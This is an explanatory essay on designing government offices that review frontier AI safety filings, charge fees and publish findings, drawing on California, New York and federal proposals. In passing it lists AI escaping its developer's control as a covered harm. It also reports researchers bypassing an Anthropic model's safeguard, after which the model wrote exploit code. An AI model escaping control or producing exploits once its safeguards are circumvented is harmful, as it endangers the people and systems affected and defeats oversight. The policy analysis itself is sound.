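# How to design a government body that reviews frontier AI safety certifications, charges fees and publishes findings

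## What a certifying body for frontier AI does

A certifying body for frontier AI is a government office that receives safety documents from the companies building the most capable AI models, checks them or has someone else check them, and reports to the public. California legislators proposed such an office in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. New York has since created one, and a bill now before Congress would give similar work to a new official in the Department of Commerce. The proposals share many terms and several numerical thresholds, but they differ a good deal in what the office would do.

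### Which models, which companies, which harms

"Frontier AI" became a regulatory category in 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the term for highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model, such as those behind today's chatbots, learns from very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, partly because nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to be dangerous. They suggested that regulators start with the amount of computation used in training, because it can be measured.

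Legislators did much the same. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers any foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to reach that total. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning, so a company could not stay under it by splitting the work into stages.

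Legislators use computation to define which models are covered, and developers' finances to decide which of them carry the heavier duties. In California, these are developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) gives the same figure for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The federal FRONTIER Act would look back over 36 months and add a spending test. A "large" developer would have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, while a "very large" one would have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending. A well-financed young company that had spent $3 billion on AI development and earned $100 million over those three years would therefore escape California's heavier duties but fall within the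 federal ones.

Both tests can miss dangerous models. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that better data and better algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of their own law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Yet the U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Commerce official raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training became much more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the thresholds, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

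The harms in view are rare and very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York uses the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. The FRONTIER Act keeps those numbers and lists the routes by which the harm must come:

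- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people could not get from public sources;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or the user.

Most of the harm AI causes falls well below this threshold. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object that oversight built around catastrophe leaves out the more common harms that arise when organizations use a model, for instance to screen job applicants. A legislature can answer that other laws cover hiring, but an office with this remit would have no authority over such cases.

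### Three arrangements under one name

People use "certification" for three arrangements with different requirements for developers. All three usually start from a safety framework, the developer's written rules for testing its models, limiting their risks and deciding whether to release them. The hypothetical example below shows how much the arrangements differ.

Suppose a company with $3 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In early tests the model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus. The company adds filters, tries 2,000 more times to extract the same help, fails every time, and wants to release the model next month.

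In the strict sense, a certification is a statement, signed by one of the developer's executives, that the developer has met its legal safety duties. The office checks that the file is complete, and the release goes ahead on schedule. The public can conclude that the company has made a claim for which the state can hold it to account, but nobody outside the company needs to have seen the 2,000 attempts. SB 53 works in much the same way, but through publication. A large developer posts its framework on its website, adds a report on each new model, and faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

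If the law calls for a private examiner, the company has to open its records. The examiner reads the test logs, questions the staff and perhaps repeats the attempts. The value of the result depends on what the examiner is checking. An auditor checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government licenses or designates to assess models against a stated standard, can also judge whether the precautions are good enough. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo both kinds of review. The IVO would judge whether the precautions are sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

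The public can conclude from a favorable report that a qualified outsider examined one version of the model under stated conditions and was satisfied. Kalkar and colleagues insist that someone has to examine the model again once the developer updates it. They also repeat a warning from other researchers that examiners are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" if they see only what the developer chooses to show.

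Approval is government permission that a company needs before it may train or release a model. Among the federal bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to this. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy program for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If officials approve a model, the public can conclude that the government has looked at the evidence and accepted the remaining risk, but not that the model has been proven safe. Officials would also share the blame for any accident, which gives them a reason to be slow.

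A power to stop a model differs from a power to approve one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model without prior approval, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it only after determining that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Why have such a body, and why not

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and the evidence of them is in developers' internal tests and logs. Anderljung and colleagues therefore called for registration and reporting duties that would let regulators see what is under development. Voluntary access has been a poor substitute for such duties. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld details from outside evaluators and demanded results on very short timelines.

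A developer also bears only part of the harm that its model might do. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a company $50 million in lost sales and cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by one in a thousand. The expected benefit to society is $100 million, so the delay is worthwhile. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying out $10 billion, its own expected saving is only $10 million, and releasing now makes more commercial sense. Competition makes this worse, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. A rule that binds all developers removes this competitive disadvantage, at least among the companies the law can reach.

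These arguments support oversight of some kind. The narrower argument for a dedicated office is that a prosecutor can sue after a disaster, but someone with technical training has to read the files before one. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation would probably not suffice and that government should consider supervisory powers or licensing. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which gives their support for regulating their own industry some weight, though a skeptic could equally see large companies helping to shape rules they can afford to follow.

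The objection about cost comes mostly from industry and its allies. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He may well be right about AI law in general, but the argument is weaker against frontier laws, whose revenue thresholds spare small companies the heaviest duties. His group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure can't be used to estimate what it would cost to run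 one office that reviews a handful of developers.

Entry barriers are a more serious worry, because a fixed cost that is minor for a large company can deter a new competitor. Revenue thresholds reduce this problem, but a company that earns one dollar over the threshold takes on a whole new set of duties. Requiring approval would create the highest barrier, since a young company may not have the money to wait through a long review.

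Weak measurement is, to my mind, the objection that should most shape the design.

When a test produces no event in n independent tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For the 2,000 failed attempts, that is 0.15 percent, so 100,000 similar attempts by real users could succeed as many as 150 times, or more if attackers are more inventive than the testers. Kalkar and colleagues describe the field's methods as immature and its standards as incomplete, even though several of them work for evaluation organizations and so have an interest in the field's growth. Poor tests do little damage if the office offers only a signed statement, which gives the public little assurance anyway, but people would trust an official approval far more than such tests can justify.

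Regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor the industry it oversees, is a danger for both private examiners and government officials. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and contractors, and a government office would have to hire from the same pool. They worry about a shared outlook as much as financial ties, because people with the same training and friends may overlook the same risks.

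Other critics would keep the state's role light. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* objects even to transparency, warning that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers might use. Together, the arguments give much more support to an office that can demand information and test claims than to one that vouches for safety.

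### The jobs to assign

Any certification scheme involves receiving filings, examining them, charging for the work, publishing results and enforcing the law. These five jobs can be split among several offices. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The same office will publish anonymized yearly summaries, while the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions and the attorney general enforces it, as the National Law Review explains. New York has given more of the work to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

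Each job involves a choice that affects the others. An office that only receives files can be small and cheap, while one that repeats tests needs engineers, secure computers and a steady income. If developers provide that income, the law has to keep them from using it as leverage. Publishing findings lets outsiders check the office's work, but some findings would help an attacker. Enforcement depends on the examination, because a penalty for false statements won't deter anyone if no one can detect them.

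### Laws and bills, as of December 2026

Kalkar and colleagues tracked the state verification laws to October 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) covers the main federal bill to December 1. Federal bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the outgoing Congress.

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047.
- September 2025: Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act; Congress has not passed it.
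- September 29, 2025: Newsom signed California's SB 53; most duties began on January 1, 2026, and others follow on January 1, 2027.
- March 27, 2026: Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- May 2026: Connecticut enacted HB 5222, which sets up a pilot program with up to five IVOs.
- June 2026: Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft with a three-year bar on certain state AI laws.
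- July 2026: Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925); it has not passed, and Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.
- September 2026: California enacted SB 813, a voluntary scheme for designating IVOs, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register by 2029.

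## California's proposed Frontier Model Division

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* records that legislators amended the bill ten times before it reached the governor. The Frontier Model Division, the office at the center of the bill, changed along the way. The draft of July 3, 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), sets out a complete plan for the Division. Developers would file with the Division, which would read the filings, charge for the work and report to the public. Legislators removed the Division from the bill about six weeks later.

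### The certification

The July draft applied to developers of "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, and give the Division a copy. If the developer changed the protocol, it had ten business days to send the new version.

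After that came a yearly certification that the developer had met the act's safety duties. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign it under penalty of perjury. The duty lasted as long as the model, or any version of it under the developer's control, remained in public or commercial use. Each certification had to cover at least the following:

- the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
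- the risk that the developer could follow its own protocol and still fail to prevent such a harm;
- how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the documents read, the tests behind the claim and the contact details of any outsiders who had vouched for it;
- from 2028, the latest audit report.

Asking developers to assess the weaknesses of their own protocols was sensible, because an executive who has sworn that the remaining risk is small can't easily argue after an accident that nobody had considered it. The contact details would also have given a reviewer someone to call.

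The bill also required a developer to file a certification within 30 days after first releasing a model. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which tried 2,000 times to get its model to give dangerous help with a virus, had spent $200 million on computing and released the model on March 1, 2027. Its certification would have been due by March 31, after the public had been using the model for a month. The bill forbade any release that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the company itself would have judged whether the risk was reasonable.

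Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an officer who misjudged a risk in good faith would not have committed it. A prosecutor with the company's logs could prove that a sworn number of tests was false, but whether safeguards were "reasonable" is a judgment, and it would be very hard to prove that an officer did not believe they were. The threat of prosecution would probably have made the factual parts of the filings more accurate and the rest more cautiously worded.

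From January 1, 2028, each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to assess its internal controls and its compliance with the act. The auditor's signed report would have listed any violations. Until then, the Division would have had little evidence besides the developer's own account.

### What the Division would do with the filings

The draft required the Division each year to review the certifications and publish "summarized findings" based on them. It set no minimum level of detail for these summaries and did not specify whether they would name companies. This mattered because developers would not have had to publish their protocols or certifications themselves. The Division would also have published anonymized versions of the incident reports that developers had to send it within 72 hours of learning of an incident.

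If a filing looked wrong, the Division could advise the attorney general, who could sue. For a first violation, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or $20 million for the company in the example. For later violations, the limit was 30 percent, or $60 million. A court could order a shutdown only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

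The Division had no power to fine anyone, inspect a developer's systems or run its own tests. Protocols had to describe the developer's tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, but the draft gave the Division no right of access to the model. Its staff could therefore have spotted an incomplete or implausible filing, but would have had much more trouble finding errors in a complete and plausible one.

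The Division's guidance had also become less binding since the spring. The March draft required developers to incorporate it into their safety work, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). By July they only had to "consider" it, along with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and other standards bodies.

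The Division did have real rule-making power over the computing thresholds. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, it had to issue regulations updating the amount of computation that made a model subject to the law. It could raise or lower the figure, whereas the federal FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its thresholds. But the Division could not change the $100 million cost test. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June amendments, presented this limit as a reassurance to smaller companies. The limit also left a gap, because no regulation from the Division could have brought a dangerous model trained from scratch for $60 million under the law.

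The draft also gave the Division several jobs that had little to do with reading filings. The Division would have had to describe which AI events might justify a state of emergency, appoint a committee to advise the governor on declaring one, appoint another committee on open-source AI, and draft model jury instructions for lawsuits under the act. The new office would have needed emergency planners and trial lawyers as well as engineers, and these tasks would have left less time for the certifications.

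### The board and its executive officer

A five-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised the Division from January 2026. The governor would have appointed three members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed one more, and the draft set no requirements for these two members' backgrounds.

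The governor could also appoint an executive officer to run the board's administration, subject to Senate confirmation, and could dismiss the officer at any time without giving a reason. A governor who chose three of the five board members and the executive officer could have made the Division lenient. The draft also let Division employees report the Division's own violations to the State Auditor.

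The July draft set no terms of office for board members and no rules of its own about their financial interests. The final bill limited members to eight consecutive years and barred anyone with a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. It also enlarged the board to nine members, with seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It kept the industry seat, but that member would have had to come from a company the board didn't regulate, or to have left a covered developer and sold any shares in it.

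### A fee the Division could not spend

The Division had to charge fees, including one for each certification. The committee's June summary describes fees "sufficient to cover the reasonable costs" of the Division's work, meaning the Division had to recover what it spent. The July draft called for fees that "do not exceed" those costs, so the Division could charge less than its costs but not more.

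The fee would have covered the costs of the whole section of law that created the Division, so frontier developers would have paid for the open-source committee and the jury instructions as well as the review of their own filings. The fee would not have covered the attorney general's lawsuits, which fell under a different part of the act.

All fees went into a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund. The Division could use that money "only upon appropriation by the Legislature", a condition in the bill since its introduction in February. An appropriation is the Legislature's permission to spend public money, which it normally grants in the yearly budget.

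Suppose the Division had needed $5 million a year and five developers had each paid $1 million in fees. The Division could not have spent any of that money until legislators approved an amount for the year. If they had approved $3 million, the other $2 million would have stayed in the fund. A developer that wanted a weaker reviewer could have paid its fee and lobbied the budget committees to approve less.

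Getting started would have been even harder, because nobody would file a certification or pay a fee until someone trained a model that the bill covered. The Assembly committee described these models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The Division would still have had to issue its first threshold regulations by January 2027. The bill appropriated no money, so the first staff would have depended on ordinary state funds.

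The appropriations committees of both houses considered how much money the Division would need. Each placed the bill on its suspense file, where the committees hold costly bills until they decide on them together. BillSponsor lists their fiscal analyses, dated May 3, May 16 and August 5, 2024, but doesn't give the estimates. The California Legislature's 2025 fiscal analysis of SB 53 gives a rough sense of scale. In it, the Government Operations Agency, which handles much of the state's administration, estimated that planning a public computing cluster and writing one report about it would cost $2.5 million. The Division would have been permanent, with technical staff and a dozen statutory duties, so it is hard to see how it could have cost less over several years. Still, even the $1 million fee in the example would have been at most 1 percent of the computing cost of the cheapest model trained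 from scratch that the bill covered.

### From the Department of Technology to no division at all

The bill first placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's own computer projects. In June, amendments in the Assembly privacy committee moved it to the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency, and put it under the new board, which the draft expressly made independent of the department.

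The same amendments gave outside auditors a much larger role. The March draft already required the Division to accredit third parties that could certify developers. Under the June version, from 2028 no developer could have released a covered model without a certificate of compliance from an auditor whom the Division had accredited for a three-year period. The committee insisted that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", and it was true that no official would approve a model. But a company might reasonably regard a certificate it needs from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a product as a license.

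Legislators struck the accreditation scheme in July and replaced it with the yearly audit. The change cut the Division's paperwork, but it also meant that auditors could no longer block a release by withholding a certificate, as they could have under the June version. A damning audit report would only have given the attorney general evidence. The idea of state vetting later returned in a milder form. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of AB 1405 for a July 2025 hearing, describes a process for enrolling AI auditors through the Government Operations Agency, with minimum standards for their work.

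On August 15, 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3, with amendments that removed the Division, its fees and its fund. According to Wiener's announcement, the change would simplify the structure with little loss of accountability, because the bill had always left enforcement to the attorney general. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury, which, according to the announcement, opponents had misrepresented.

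The final, enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gave some of the Division's work to other bodies. The Government Operations Agency took over the thresholds and guidance and also had to write binding rules for auditors. The nine-member board had to approve the thresholds, guidance and rules before they took effect. Developers would send their yearly statements and incident reports to the attorney general.

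| | February and March 2024 | July 3, 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main office | Division in the Department of Technology | Division under a five-seat board | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-seat board |
| Recipient of filings | Division | Division | Attorney general |
| Penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside check | Third parties accredited by the Division | Yearly audit from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026 |
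| Published | Division's summarized findings | Division's summarized findings | Developers' redacted protocols and audit reports |
| Fees | Yes, spent only upon appropriation | Yes, spent only upon appropriation | None |

The final text did not reassign the job of reading the filings. The attorney general would have received them, but no official would have had to review them each year or tell the public what they showed. The final text was stronger than the July draft in some other respects, since audits would have started two years earlier and the public would have seen redacted copies of the protocols and audit reports. People outside government could have studied those copies, but not the unredacted versions that the attorney general could request.

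Penalties also became narrower, as the attorney general could seek the penalty based on computing costs only for a violation that had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a company had misdescribed its tests without causing either, the attorney general would have had to rely on injunctions and other relief.

Removing the Division does not seem to have won over the bill's opponents in the Senate. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, when it still included the Division, and accepted the final version 30 to 9. But so many other provisions had changed by then that the effect of removing the Division can't be determined from the votes.

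### Arguments about the Division

In SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), a letter of May 8, a coalition of trade groups told the Senate Appropriations Committee that this work belonged with the federal government, which was already addressing the issue, and not with a state. The concern about duplication had some force, since a developer could have faced different guidance from California and the federal government. The bill's final text partly addressed this by requiring California's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of NIST and the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The claim that the federal government would deal with the problem looks weaker now, because Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law.

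Opposition to the bill went well beyond industry, so a legislator could not have attributed all of it to companies protecting their profits. The opponents listed by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, included the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee and AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. These critics objected to the bill as a whole, not to the Division in particular.

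Supporters mostly defended the scheme by stressing how little it required. Senator Wiener's office called the bill a "light touch" measure that turned promises the largest AI companies had already made into law. The Assembly committee called risk assessments before release the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect of the industry. This was a good answer to the charge that the bill would crush developers, but a weaker argument for a new office. If the companies were already doing the work, a skeptic could ask why the state needed a division to review it.

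A better argument for the Division is that the attorney general would need technical help. Wiener told a legislative hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript, that the attorney general could hold a developer accountable for failing to conduct the evaluation or take the required precautions. But lawyers can act on a bad evaluation only if someone with technical training recognizes it as bad. The Division would have employed such people to read every filing, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Wiener's explanation for removing it is therefore only half convincing, because the attorney general could still enforce the rules but would not have the Division's staff to identify which filings to investigate.

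### The veto and SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed the final version on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data. He agreed that safety protocols were necessary and that the state had a role, but argued that any solution should be based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

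Newsom's point about small models was fair, because only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million cost test. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computation used to train them and differs mainly in imposing much lighter duties. None of his stated reasons for the veto concerned the Frontier Model Division, which had been removed from the bill more than a month earlier, so the veto is poor evidence that California rejected the idea of such an office.

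SB 53 followed the report of a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. It divided what was left of the Division's work among existing offices, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets out. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. The Department of Technology, the Division's first home, can recommend but not make changes to the legal definitions. The attorney general enforces the law and receives reports from whistleblowers, and the Government Operations Agency houses a consortium to plan the public computing cluster. SB 53 left out the yearly certification, the board, the fee and the duty to publish findings on developers' filings. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties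 of up to $10 million, but legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million to meet opponents' objections.

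## Where to place the body and who governs it

When legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047, no other office took over the job of reading developers' filings. A government could assign that work to several kinds of body. New York has added an office to an existing department, and a proposed ballot measure in California would create a new commission. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block dangerous models. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has helped develop a similar plan.

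| | New York's office | California's proposed commission | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Part of a state department | Independent state entity | Federal agency | Public-private or self-regulatory body under federal oversight |
| Leadership | Superintendent of Financial Services | Seven appointed members and an executive director | For Congress to decide | A board that includes independent experts |
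| Power over releases | None on safety grounds | Limited delays and emergency orders | Can block or reverse them | None at first; later, models must pass its tests |

### An office inside an existing department

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) already supervises the state's banks and insurers. Its new AI office will report to the department's superintendent, not to a board. Kaitlin Asrow was acting superintendent in February 2026, when she gave legislators the budget testimony in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (2026).

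The RAISE Act gives the office a registration system. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and must be renewed every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. It only identifies the developer, whereas California's Division would have received an executive's sworn account of a model's risks.

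Developers report safety information to the office separately. Every three months, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This rule covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

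The office could probably close that gap itself by writing regulations that require more reporting or publication. It also decides what else the disclosure statement must contain, so it might be able to require a signed safety certification there, although a developer could argue in court that this went beyond the act.

The office's own penalty is small. After a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These violations include a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework.

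When the governor signed the original act in December 2025, Government Technology's *New York's New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* described an office that would assess large developers and issue annual reports. IRMI lists narrower duties under the final version. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed and, from January 2028, report to the governor and legislature on anonymized incidents. It has no stated duty to test models or judge whether developers' precautions are good enough.

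### A new commission

The proposed California AI Safety Commission would have far more power. An initiative, a proposed law that voters can adopt directly, would create it. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed the text in January, a routine step before supporters collect signatures. The seven members would need expertise in a field such as AI technology, AI safety, corporate governance or the economics of technological change. An executive director, staff and advisory committees would support them.

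The commission would set a capability threshold and decide each year which companies it regulates. Each company would submit a protection plan covering workforce displacement, safety risks and loss of human control. The commission would then issue a yearly certification, which it could later modify or revoke. This certification is a government decision about the company, so it is closer to an approval than to the signed statement in California's 2024 bill.

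A company would also have to notify the commission before expanding its AI's capabilities, and the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. The commission could issue emergency orders, investigate and certify independent evaluators. For some violations, it could fine a company up to 20 percent of its revenue from California. A company earning $2 billion there could face a fine of $400 million, while New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million.

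The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The measure's remit is wide enough to include job losses, so its commission would avoid part of that criticism. But the commission would need labor economists as well as virologists and security engineers, and it might have to decide whether a company with excellent safeguards should lose its certification because its product displaces too many workers. That is a very different judgment from assessing safeguards, and a seven-member board would probably find it more divisive.

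Writing the scheme into an initiative would also make mistakes harder to correct, because California's legislature generally cannot amend a statute passed by voters unless the measure allows it. The commission could adjust technical details such as the threshold by regulation, but it could not fix a flaw in its basic powers that way.

### A federal agency that can block models

Amodei published his essay on June 10, 2026. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for risks including cybersecurity and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) adds loss of control.

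He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a plan for an evaluator without that power. The two companies therefore disagree about whether the agency should have this power. That question matters most for the agency's legal form, because only a public authority acting under a statute could order an unwilling developer to withdraw a model.

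Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* refers to "a designated agency", so Congress could choose an existing agency or create one. If Congress copied the FAA, which is part of the Department of Transportation, a single administrator would run the agency. An administrator would make decisions faster than a commission, and it would be easier to know whom to blame for a bad one. But the president and the industry would need to persuade only one person.

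An episode that same month showed the problems that arise when officials can stop a model but have no procedure for doing so. According to the South African news site TechCentral, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Amazon researchers had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had found flaws in software and in one case written code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said followed no rules or playbook.

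The company had an interest in describing the process as arbitrary. Still, both sides would have known what evidence mattered if a statute had set the tests, the deadlines and a right of appeal. Such a statute would not by itself have removed the export-control power, which a future administration could use to bypass the agency.

### A standards body under government oversight

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on July 14, proposes a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). TechCentral reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only "a good starting point for discussions".

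The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier, and would update the benchmarks regularly. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

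Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Bessent's involvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2026) reports that the SEC would oversee the new body in that version. The SEC has supervised FINRA for decades, but it is less clear whether it could tell a good test for biological weapons from a poor one. An overseer that can't judge the body's work can only check that the body followed its own procedures.

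The board's composition needs more precise rules than Hassabis gives. In his essay, he asks only for a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, although TechCentral describes a "majority-independent board". A board of eleven with two independent experts, one open-source representative and eight company executives would meet his requirement.

Moving from voluntary to compulsory testing is also harder than the essay suggests. A private body can't shut a company out of the national market on its own authority, so Congress would have to pass a law, and by then companies would have had time to work out which parts of the tests to oppose. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, told reporters that a standard without penalties is "only a suggestion", which reasonably describes the body's voluntary first phase.

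### What "independent" means after Trump v. Slaughter

Legislators have often tried to protect regulators from political pressure by putting several commissioners in charge for fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for good reason. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that protection in 1914. In March 2025, President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming that they had neglected their duties or done anything wrong. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

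Slaughter sued and lost. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on removing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officials who use it. The court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it created independent commissions.

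The ruling covers officials who exercise executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three examples from the decision: writing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. An AI commission that could block a release would almost certainly be exercising executive power. One that only tested models and published the results might not be, and the justices left open how to treat agencies that exercise no executive power. Congress therefore faces a trade-off between giving an AI regulator power over companies and legally protecting it from the president.

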